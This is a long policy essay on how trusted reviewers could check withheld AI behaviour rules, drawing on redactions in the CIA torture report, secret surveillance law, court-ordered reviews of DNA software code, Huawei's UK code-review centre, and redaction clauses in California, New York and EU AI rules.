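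The CIA had good reason to protect some of this material, since naming an intercepted phone line would warn the people using it. But the report could have said that a fact came from "another intelligence source" without identifying the source. Other redactions lacked this justification because they covered information already published in a declassified Senate report and in books by former officers that the agency had approved.

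Over the next four months the two sides reduced more than 400 disagreements to a few. According to techyes (2014), Feinstein said the version released on 9 December contained 93% of the information. If that figure is comparable with the earlier one, the committee recovered about half of what the CIA had removed. The committee was also short of time, because Republicans were likely to win the Senate that November. Critics suspected the CIA of waiting for them to take over, which the agency denied. A developer could similarly wait out a reviewer whose contract is about to end. The developer and reviewer should agree beforehand on a deadline and on who settles any disagreements that remain after it.

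### How a missing name breaks a story

In 2009 the committee agreed to refer to CIA officers by pseudonyms that the agency supplied. The CIA later insisted on blacking out the pseudonyms too. The committee objected but lost the argument, because the White House supported the CIA.

Suppose, for example, that a report reads: "In May, Officer A learned that the prisoner had named the courier before the harsh treatment began. In July, Officer A told Congress that the harsh treatment had produced the name." The reader learns that one person knew the truth and told Congress something else. If a censor blacks out "Officer A" in both sentences, even though it is a false name, the reader loses the evidence of deception, because the sentences could now describe different people and an honest misunderstanding.

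Udall argued that the redactions were also unfair to the CIA's other staff. A small number of officers were largely responsible for the programme, but without labels to tell them apart, the whole agency seemed responsible. A similar problem arose in 2003, when the government published a congressional inquiry into the September 2001 attacks without 28 of its pages. Adler, Ekberg and colleagues (2014), in *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee*, note that the Saudi ambassador at the time of the attacks reportedly favoured releasing those pages so that he could answer allegations about his country.

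A pseudonym lets readers connect everything a report says about one officer, so somebody who knows the agency might work out who it is. This is a reason to remove pseudonyms, but official reports on the Abu Ghraib prison and the Iran-Contra affair had used them. Udall said that when the committee asked the CIA for any instance in the summary where a pseudonym would expose an undercover officer, the agency could not provide one.

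Redacted AI rules could have the same problem. Suppose Larch blacks out a customer's name in rules 4, 11 and 19. Readers can't see that one customer has three exceptions unless Larch replaces the name with the same label each time, such as "Customer A".

### Objections to the study

Six Republican senators dissented at length in *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014). Their strongest objection was that the committee had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. In the foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), Feinstein replied that many of them were under criminal investigation, so the CIA would not make them appear. The committee had instead used earlier interviews by the agency's inspector general and historians.

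This explains most, but not all, of the delay. The dissenters pointed out that the Justice Department closed its investigation in August 2012, more than three months before the committee approved the study and over two years before the summary came out. The committee had time to interview at least a few central figures. Senator Angus King, an independent, voted for release and thought the study was accurate, but he regretted in *Additional Views* that the two parties had not done the work together.

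The dissenters also complained that the CIA had not been given a draft to check before the committee's first vote. Udall countered that the agency identified only one factual error in its eventual 122-page response, and that the committee quickly fixed it. But the dissenters list other corrections. For example, the committee reworded a statement that the CIA's inspector general had "uncovered" unauthorised techniques used on one detainee, when he had only heard disputed allegations. A reviewer of AI rules should let the developer check a draft for mistakes, provided that the reviewer decides what to change.

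Both sides had read the same files but still disagreed on some points. The study found that the CIA had information about the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden before any of its detainees mentioned the courier. The dissenters replied that analysts did not see his importance until detainees discussed him. Both claims could be true, because the CIA could have had the information without recognising its importance. The study also described a statement by the detainee Abu Zubaydah in May 2002 as coming before his enhanced interrogation. The dissenters answered that interrogators had already kept him awake for long periods in April. That dispute depends partly on when one thinks the harsh treatment began.

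By 2013 the CIA held that nobody could know whether it would have obtained the same intelligence by other means. King observed that its leaders had expressed no such doubt while the programme was running. His point supports the committee's finding that the CIA overstated its evidence, even if the effect of the methods remains disputed. The committee published the dissent alongside the study, which lets outsiders see where the readers disagreed. A panel certifying AI rules should also publish any dissent alongside its findings.

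### Briefings without staff

The committee's staff had years to work through the detention files, but the handful of congressional leaders whom President Bush's administration briefed on another secret programme had almost no help. After the 2001 attacks, Bush had authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders.

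Rockefeller attended a briefing in July 2003 and handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010) quotes his explanation that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff or counsel. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme, according to CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*. He also thought the programme resembled the data-mining project that Congress was then shutting down. UPI (2005) reported that he planned to keep a copy of the letter somewhere secure.

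He released it in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had exposed the programme and the administration had cited the briefings as evidence of congressional oversight. Other leaders said they had learned little from the briefings. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the committee, remembered hearing about a technical change but not about spying on people in the United States. Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, said his one briefing had left out important details.

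Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, was unconvinced. He said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. In a statement carried in The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*, he said Rockefeller had other ways to act and had used none. Rockefeller could probably have pressed harder, but when reporters asked what a briefed member could have done, the White House spokesman referred them to Congress.

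Rockefeller later described his briefings on CIA detention as part of a "box checking exercise" that let the administration claim it had informed Congress. An AI developer could use a private briefing for a well-known expert in the same way. To prevent this, the developer should let anyone it briefs publish their own statement, even if only to say that they could not evaluate what they heard.

### Readers who may not describe the problem

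A reader with enough time and help may find a serious problem and still be unable to tell the public what it is. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall were in this position in 2011, as Congress prepared to renew section 215 of the Patriot Act. The public text let the government obtain a court order for "any tangible things" relevant to certain investigations. Since 2006, the surveillance court had secretly interpreted it as allowing the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, including who called whom and when.

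Both senators knew how the government was interpreting the law from their work on the committee, but the interpretation was classified, so they could warn only that it would surprise people. Wyden proposed an amendment stating that officials should not "secretly reinterpret public laws" in ways inconsistent with the public's understanding. Congress renewed the law, and most people learned what the senators had meant only when the court's order leaked in June 2013.

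*Is "Secret Law" Really Either?* (Donesa, 2014) argues that this was not secret law and that Congress had properly authorised the programme. Donesa was chief counsel to the House intelligence committee for most of the period. The text of section 215 was public and had no classified annex. The intelligence and judiciary committees received information about the programme. In 2009 and 2011 the Justice Department also sent letters describing the bulk collection and asked the committees to make them available to every member before Congress voted on renewal. House rules deliberately leave oversight of intelligence methods to one committee, and other members can rely on its advice.

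Two courts had accepted a similar argument by 2013. One judge thought it unnecessary to ask how many of the 535 members had read the letters, because they had all had the chance to. Some House members disputed this and said nobody had shown them the 2011 letter before the vote, a complaint Donesa acknowledges. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme, and that Congress could not have approved an interpretation that many members and the whole public knew nothing about.

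Even if Donesa is right about Congress, voters could read the law and still not know what it allowed. AI rules can have secret interpretations too. Larch might publish a rule that its model "respects users' privacy", then tell its trainers in a memo that the rule does not cover conversations about Larch's competitors.

In March 2026, Wyden issued another warning, about section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The section lets the government collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. He told the Senate that several administrations had refused to declassify a matter that "directly affects the privacy rights of Americans", and predicted that people would be "stunned" to learn of it. Schneier on Security's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (2026) reproduces the passage, and Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes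 Off Again* compares it with his warning in 2011.

Wyden told the Senate in April that the Director of National Intelligence had refused to release the information, so he had written a classified explanation for his colleagues (Congressional Record, 2026). Two congressional staff members said it had caused a stir in Washington, but the press barely covered it (Mother Jones, *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, 2026).

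Wyden was also pressing for the release of a separate document, a surveillance court opinion of 17 March that found serious failures to follow the rules for section 702. Some news reports confused the two matters, an easy mistake because Wyden could not describe either. The Intercept (2026) reported that on 30 April Tom Cotton, the committee's chairman, warned of "consequences" for "distorting highly classified material". The next day Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May, according to Capitol Releases. The opinion was still secret in June, when Wyden (2026) was urging senators to read his classified letter about it.

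The public cannot tell whether Cotton's accusation is fair. Wyden's 2011 warning proved accurate, which is a reason to take him seriously, but it does not show that he is right this time.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a member can reveal a secret in a speech. Udall did this in December 2014, when he described the main findings of the CIA's internal review to the Senate. He was about to leave office, so he risked less than a colleague who hoped to stay on the committee. A reviewer of AI rules would not have this legal protection, so before starting work, the reviewer should get the developer's written permission to publish certain adverse findings, such as "rule 12 contradicts the public promise on privacy", without revealing the rule's wording.

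## Experts reading secret program code: DNA software in New York and Huawei equipment in Britain

Engineers who review secret software often face similar limits on what they may say. They read *source code*, the instructions that programmers write, which the owner may treat as a trade secret. In 2016 a federal judge in New York let a defence expert read the code of a DNA program on condition that the expert did not discuss it. In Britain, a centre funded by the Chinese company Huawei has examined the code of Huawei's telecoms equipment since 2010, and for several years a government-led board published the main findings.

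Both groups of experts found problems that outsiders could not have seen. The British experts also spent years trying to confirm that the code they were reading was the code running in the equipment.

### What the DNA program calculated

A swab from a gun may carry DNA from several people. Laboratories measure DNA at set places called *loci*, where people differ. Each person has two variants at each locus, one from each parent. If the DNA comes from one person, an analyst can compare those variants directly with a suspect's. In a mixture, the variants overlap, and the analyst may not know how many people contributed. In small samples, a contributor's variant can also fail to show up, and a stray fragment of DNA can appear.

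New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse such mixtures. The program compared two explanations of the DNA data, one in which the suspect was a contributor and one in which an unknown person was. The result is a *likelihood ratio*:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here E is the data, Hp is the prosecution's explanation and Hd is the defence's. A ratio of 100 means that the data are 100 times as likely if the suspect contributed as if he did not. The odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily 100 to 1. A ratio below 1 means that the data are more likely if he did not contribute.

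FST calculated a ratio for each of 15 loci and multiplied them together. It repeated the calculation with the variant frequencies of four ethnic groups, and the lab reported the lowest result. For the court, the lab described a ratio of 1 to 10 as "limited" support for the prosecution, 10 to 100 as "moderate", 100 to 1,000 as "strong", and anything higher as "very strong".

### One expert under a protective order

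The lab used FST in about 1,350 cases from 2011 to the beginning of 2017. Defence lawyers repeatedly asked for the source code, and the lab refused, saying it was proprietary. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, report that the lab refused even to let experts review the code under a *protective order*, a court order that lets people see confidential material but restricts what they do with it. After litigation in one case, the lab released the data from its validation study, but only on paper, so the defence team had to scan the pages and transcribe some of them.

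Valerie Caproni was the first judge to order the lab to hand over the code, in *United States v. Johnson*. Police had found two guns in socks behind a refrigerator in a Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying. FST gave a ratio of 156 for the DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other. In July 2016 Caproni ruled that the code was relevant to whether the court should admit this evidence, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. She also issued a protective order that barred the lawyers and experts from sharing or discussing the code.

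Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a forensics consultancy in Ohio, reviewed the code for the defence. He found a function that removed whole loci from the calculation without notifying the user. For each locus, the program added up the population frequencies of the variants in the evidence. If the sum was 97% or more in any of the four ethnic groups, it dropped the locus. The lab had not described this step in its published papers or its sworn testimony.

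Suppose, as a simplified example, that three loci give ratios of 20, 10 and 0.1. Their product is 20, or "moderate" support for the prosecution. The third locus favours the suspect, perhaps because he has a rare variant that did not turn up on the gun. If the program drops that locus, the ratio rises to 200, or "strong" support, and the lab's report does not mention the omission. Dropping a locus that points towards the suspect can also help him.

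The lab added the function to fix a mathematical problem that could skew results. Staff found the problem soon after the lab began using FST in 2011, so they took the program offline and recoded parts of it. Matthews and colleagues explain that the variant frequencies at a locus sometimes added up to more than 100%, which makes no sense. The lab dealt with this by discarding any locus whose total came near the limit. It ran a "performance check" but did not repeat its full validation study. It also did not tell the state commission that had approved the original program. Eugene Lien, a senior member of the lab's staff, later said the lab did not need to, because the change "did not affect the methodology of the program".

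The public could read only part of Adams's statement to the court. In one visible sentence, Adams wrote that the correctness of the software's behaviour "should be seriously questioned", but the redactions hid much of the explanation. Defendants in other FST cases therefore knew that an expert had doubts but could not find out whether those doubts applied to their own cases.

In September 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the order. She did so the following month, and ProPublica published the code with two unredacted expert statements. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the lab did not oppose the request. The lab's lawyer wrote that it stood behind the science and would continue to defend FST. She added that the redactions had worsened the public's "substantial misunderstanding" of the code.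 The lab considered Adams's criticisms cosmetic and the calculations reliable.

### How much the dropped data mattered

Once the code was public, others could measure the function's effect. Matthews and colleagues ran FST with the function on and off, using 439 mixtures that the lab had made from the DNA of known people. The function dropped data in 104 of them (23.7%).

The change altered the verbal label in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed DNA. The researchers then compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. In five of these 28,000 comparisons, the function turned a correct exclusion into a false inclusion, and in four it did the reverse. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed the ratios of innocent people towards inclusion. In their table, however, FST wrongly implicated someone 23 times whether the function was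 on or off.

The function had more effect on weak results. Among the 294 comparisons with non-contributors that gave ratios between 0.001 and 1,000, about 39% changed label. Johnson's ratio of 156 was in that range, but the percentage doesn't apply directly to his case because the researchers chose mixtures they knew the function affected.

Adams and two defence lawyers co-wrote the paper, so they had an interest in the answer, but they wrote that they had found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to disadvantage the defence. Their figures suggest that the change would not have overturned most FST results, as the lab maintained. But the figures also undermine Lien's reason for not reporting the change, because it altered the calculation for nearly a quarter of the lab's own test samples. Adams found the function by reading the code, but measuring its effect took a separate experiment, which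 the second group could do only because the judge had lifted the order.

Nearly all judges had admitted FST results, but Mark Dwyer, a state judge, excluded them in two cases in 2014 and in two more in October 2017.

### What an expert must be allowed to do

A New Jersey court later had to decide how much freedom a code reviewer needs. Police had arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. The state relied on TrueAllele, a commercial program for analysing DNA mixtures, to link him to a revolver and a ski mask. Pickett's lawyers asked for the code, and the program's owner, Cybergenetics, offered to let an expert inspect it on strict terms.

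The expert would have had to read the code on the company's computer, at a time and place the company chose, under supervision and on video. He could take notes only by hand and would have to give them to the company. Any breach would bring an automatic fine of $1 million. Cybergenetics later agreed to let him keep his notes but kept most of the other terms.

Adams, again the defence expert, said he could not do a rigorous review this way because he could not compile or run the code. A ban on email would also stop him from consulting biologists and statisticians. He doubted that any expert would accept such broad financial liability. The defence proposed its own order, under which he would use a computer without a network connection but could install the software he needed and copy short extracts into a sealed report. The order excluded anyone with a commercial interest in a competing product,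 and breaching it could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and testified for the state, argued that nobody needed to see the code because more than 30 validation studies supported TrueAllele and defendants could test the program online. He also estimated that reading its 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. That estimate is a better argument for giving experts search tools than for limiting them to pencil and paper.

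The trial judge refused the defence request, but the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). The court noted that Perlin had not mentioned his company's part in the validation studies. Nobody outside the company had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, had also pointed out that the version in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited.

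The court held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the source code can have it under a suitable protective order. He can also have the records of the program's design, testing, faults and changes. A judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the owner's trade secrets, and any other relevant factors. The ruling covers pretrial hearings on whether the science behind new DNA software is reliable, and leaves questions about the trial itself for later. According to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*, the court wanted the protective order to have "teeth", with penalties such as suspending a lawyer's licence or prosecuting someone who broke it.

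The court was less careful about the history. It wrote that the review of FST had shown the program to be unreliable and that it "had to be eliminated". In fact, the lab had replaced FST with a newer tool and still defended the old one. The court also relied on reports of errors in STRmix, a rival program. Two weeks later the company behind it, STRmix (2021), replied that some of what outside groups had told the court about its software was wrong.

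Experts in another review of TrueAllele started with pen and paper and later won an electronic copy that they could run, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). A reviewer of AI rules similarly needs to be able to search the text, see its revision history and consult specialists. The developer can reasonably insist on an isolated computer and penalties for leaks, but if the penalties are so severe that no competent expert would risk them, the developer is in effect refusing access.

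### A permanent review centre

Court-ordered reviews happen only when a defendant asks for one and a judge agrees. British officials worried about the security of the country's phone and internet network, much of which used Huawei equipment, so they wanted continuous checks on Huawei. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff, 38 people by the end of 2018, worked for a Huawei subsidiary but held the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

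Parliament's intelligence committee doubted in 2013 that such a centre could be independent of Huawei's headquarters. It recommended that the staff work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, or at least that officials supervise the centre more closely and help choose its staff. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) reviewed these concerns, and the government set up an oversight board in 2014.

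The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the phone companies. The board tried to work by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement.

The board checked the centre's independence and its competence separately. Security-cleared auditors from the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined whether Huawei's headquarters had influenced the centre's budget, hiring, choice of work or reports, while the NCSC assessed its technical work. This division is sensible because accountants can tell whether a company has underfunded its reviewers but not whether the reviewers have missed a flaw.

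The public learned a good deal about what the centre found but less about which equipment it had evaluated. The board published its 2018 and 2019 reports without confidential annexes and said they contained its full analysis. But when an MP asked about 5G equipment, ministers said that a list of what the centre had and had not evaluated was commercially sensitive, as Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office* records.

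### Matching the code to the running program

A program called a compiler translates source code into a *binary*, the file of instructions that telecoms equipment runs. Reviewers prefer source code because a binary is very hard to read. But a company could, deliberately or by mistake, show them one set of code and ship a binary built from another.

To rule this out, the reviewers must build the program themselves from the code they have read and compare the result with the binary in the network. The centre called this *binary equivalence*. The two files can differ in harmless ways, such as the date inserted by the build, but the reviewers must be able to explain every difference.

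The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) disclosed that Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the source code for its products. The company re-sent all the code by December 2017, and every new package contained more than the one it replaced.

By then the centre had worked with Huawei on four products and could reliably rebuild one of them. The board expected to finish the rest by mid-2020. In the meantime it offered only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks, because nobody could trace the code in Banbury to the equipment in use.

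A year later the position looked worse. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, no British phone company had been able to install the one product the centre could rebuild, because the product depended on versions of other software that the companies did not have. The centre had not finished checking the other three products.

The difficulty came from how Huawei built its software. Its build computers still held old code and leftovers from earlier builds. Some tools were no longer supported by their makers, and some could produce different binaries from the same code. The NCSC and the centre decided that Huawei should redesign the whole process instead of fixing one product at a time.

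The board said it could not be confident that the code matched, which was a serious problem even though it did not accuse Huawei of swapping the code. The board also warned that even a perfect match would not show that the code was secure or well written.

### What the reviewers found in the code

The centre still learned a lot from code it could not match to the software running on the equipment. In 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies, some of which had also been in earlier versions.

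To test whether Huawei was improving, the board asked the centre to compare two versions of the software for a mobile base station. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. The newer one contained only six, a real improvement, but it also contained code that appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

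The centre also looked at how the software copied data in memory. An unsafe copying function does not check that the data will fit, so an attacker may be able to take control of the machine by sending too much. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe functions, but on one circuit board that handled traffic from outside the network, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions were to unsafe ones.

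In some of the code, an unsafe function had a name that contained the word "safe". A programmer or auditor who saw the name would assume the code followed the rule, even though a definition elsewhere had cancelled it. The board thought some developers might be trying "to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". A reviewer of AI rules likewise has to read the definitions as well as the rules.

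The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. It blamed poor engineering, which attackers of any nationality could exploit.

### Huawei's response and the end of the board

Huawei had rejected many of these criticisms when the centre first raised them in 2016. By early 2019, Huawei had accepted them and promised to spend $2 billion over five years improving its software. The board called this a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified, and said it had seen no credible plan.

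Guo Ping, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, claimed in a public statement that the board's report confirmed there were no "backdoors", or hidden ways into the company's equipment (Huawei, 2019). The NCSC had said only that it did not think state interference had caused the known defects. The board could not have ruled out backdoors, because it could not confirm which code was running. An AI developer might similarly exaggerate what a reviewer's certificate shows, so the contract should let the reviewer correct the developer in public.

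The results after 2019 were mixed. The next report described a flaw "of national significance" that Huawei had fixed before anyone exploited it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* said that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020. It said the company had also supplied eight product builds that met the matching requirement, and had promised to do this for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the software.

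In July 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027, partly because tighter American restrictions made new Huawei products harder to assess. American trade sanctions on Huawei had also reduced the centre's productivity, so in November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not under sanctions. The board complained that "a contractual matter" had in practice limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. It did not explain the matter, but said that no contract should restrict that choice.

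The public reports then stopped. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the *Telegraph*, attributes the decision to Nadine Dorries, then the responsible minister, and says that work in Banbury continued. The government has since replaced the board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* still listed the centre's company as active in 2026, though this does not show how much code it reviews.

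The equipment has therefore outlasted the public reports on it. The board's terms of reference required it to report to the National Security Adviser, not to the public, so ministers could stop publication without stopping the reviews. An agreement to review withheld AI rules should require the reviewer to publish a certificate on a fixed schedule and to announce when the reviews end.

### From program code to behaviour rules

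A reviewer of withheld AI rules should copy them from the developer's own systems where possible, because Huawei's deliveries of code were incomplete. The reviewer should also ask for the record of changes, because the lab added its undisclosed DNA function as a repair after approval.

The methods for matching the reviewed text to the running system work less well for AI behaviour rules. Source code determines what a program does, apart from the effects of its inputs and the machine it runs on, so reviewers who can rebuild the equipment's binary from the code know that they have read the instructions it follows. A behaviour specification only guides a model's training, and two models trained on the same text can behave differently. Nobody can therefore compile thirty rules into a model and check that it matches the one in use.

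A reviewer could still trace the steps between the text and the model. Larch could show which edition its staff used to produce training examples, and which examples went into which training run. This would be good evidence that Larch had not written one specification for the reviewer and used another. But the reviewer would need behavioural tests to find out what the model had learned.

Unwanted behaviour is also harder to trace in a model than in program code. Adams could point to the function that dropped DNA data, and other researchers could switch it off and measure the difference. If Larch's model favours Larch in arguments about data centres, it may have picked up the habit from its training data without anyone intending it, and there may be no hidden rule to find. A reviewer who finds no such rule can certify that the specification does not contain one, but not that the model is impartial.

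System prompts are closer to ordinary software, because the model receives the text itself. A reviewer can take a fingerprint of the prompt they read and compare it with that of the prompt Larch's servers are sending. They can also delete a single instruction and run the same questions again, much as Matthews and colleagues did with FST. These checks would show which prompt was in use and how the instruction affected the answers to those questions, although the model might still ignore it in other conversations.

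## Redaction rules in AI law: California, New York and the European Union

A developer like Larch could refuse any of these checks unless a law required it to cooperate. California, New York and the European Union have recently made rules about what AI developers must disclose and what they may black out. Under the two state laws, a developer must explain its redactions, but no official automatically receives the full text. In Europe, developers that sign a code of practice tell a regulator how they intend their models to behave, while the public gets a summary at most.

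### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to *large frontier developers*, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a company must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a *transparency report*, which covers the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on using it and a summary of the risk assessments. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could contribute, in one of a few ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. These ways include giving expert help with a biological weapon and escaping its developer's control.

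The required documents do not include a behaviour specification. The "restrictions" in a transparency report are closer to a usage policy, since they concern what customers may do. A developer might mention some behaviour rules in its framework, because training a model to refuse weapons questions is one way to reduce a catastrophic risk. But it could do so in one sentence, and it need not mention its rules on politics, privacy or its own commercial interests.

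California's redaction clause, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lets a developer remove what is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

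This is a weaker version of the itemised index that agencies give to American courts. The developer decides what is necessary, and no judge compares the description with the text. The clause also does not clearly forbid a developer from describing twenty deletions in one general sentence.

No state official has a routine right to read the full text. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally, but not the unredacted framework. The Attorney General could probably demand the hidden passages during a lawsuit, since developers must keep them for five years, but would need some reason to suspect a violation before suing. An employee might provide a tip, because the Act bars developers from punishing staff who manage the gravest safety risks if they report a violation.

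The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The Attorney General can seek it when a developer fails to publish a compliant document, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. These grounds do not include failing to keep the unredacted text. Smaller frontier developers must also follow the redaction clause, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

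The ban on misleading statements may matter more than the redaction clause. If a developer claims that its safeguards have no exceptions but a redacted passage contains one, the claim violates the ban. The ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the framework, and it excuses reasonable, good-faith mistakes.

The redaction clause also covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic published their behaviour specifications voluntarily, so the clause does not require them to explain anything they left out. The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A government customer could perhaps use a secrecy term in such a contract to keep a passage out of both the document and the public notice.

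### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 but had already agreed with legislators to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the Act close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

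New York's redaction clause is almost identical to California's. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) has the same grounds for redaction, the same duty to describe and justify each removal, and the same five-year period. New York also requires a framework and transparency reports but not a behaviour specification, although developers must describe their handling of catastrophic risk "in detail".

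Under New York's *S. 8828*, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the Act, and it can write new rules. Legislators mentioned that the office might require developers to send it their frameworks, but did not specify whether it would receive the unredacted versions. If it did, New York, unlike California, would have a regulator that could compare a redaction with the reason given for it.

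The office's power might even extend to requesting behaviour specifications, since it may consider further reporting that would "facilitate safety and transparency". A developer would probably object that the Act concerns catastrophic risk and not, for example, how a chatbot discusses taxes. It would also worry about leaks. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from public records requests but does not mention frameworks or specifications, so the office would have to rely on the general exemptions in the state's records law to protect them.

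### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers them one way to comply. Companies that do not sign it can show compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The part of the code that deals with behaviour rules, European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that it would cover about five to 15 companies. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Unlike the state laws, the code asks for a model specification by name. It must cover:

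- the principles the company wants the model to follow
- how the model should rank different principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt.

Companies must give the AI Office the report without redactions, unless national security laws require them. The report is normally due by the day the company releases the model, but a company can take up to 15 business days longer if the Office believes it is acting in good faith. The company must send an interim report in the meantime, but that report need not include the specification, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the Office knows the model's rules.

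A company can send the AI Office an unredacted report that still leaves out some of its rules. It can supply the specification as a link, which could lead only to the public text. The code asks for principles and refusal topics, and a company might satisfy it without including a forty-page internal policy on one of those topics. The AI Office would then have to ask for the policy.

The AI Office may also receive changes late. A company must update its report when something materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, and must usually update the reports on its most capable models every six months. If a change to a system prompt doesn't affect serious risks, the AI Office might not see it for months. Each update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes.

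Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these companies. It can demand information and access to models, and can order a recall. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Models already on the market in August 2025 have an extra year, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

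The public gets much less, because a signatory must publish only a summary of its Model Report, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The signatory can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code does not require it to mark or explain the removals, so a European reader may not know that anything is missing.

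The rules on keeping records are also incomplete. Companies must keep certain documents for at least ten years after a model's release, including detailed descriptions of their safety measures, but the list of documents does not include the specification. Rules about refusing dangerous requests probably count as safety measures, because the code gives training a model to refuse as an example, but a hidden rule on political questions probably does not count.

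AI Office staff must keep what they receive confidential, but they may not have time to study it. When the code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs who had led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They said the staff were exceptional but too few, and constantly faced urgent deadlines. Similarly, some US House members had the right to read the classified annexes but did not.

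The code requires companies to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models and to versions with the fewest safeguards. A company cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators receive the model rather than its unpublished rules, but a contract with a trusted reviewer of those rules could use the same time limit.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (code of practice and AI Act) |
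|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 for newer models |
| Public documents | Risk framework and transparency reports | Risk framework and transparency reports | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary |
| Behaviour specification | Not required | Not required | Goes to the AI Office |
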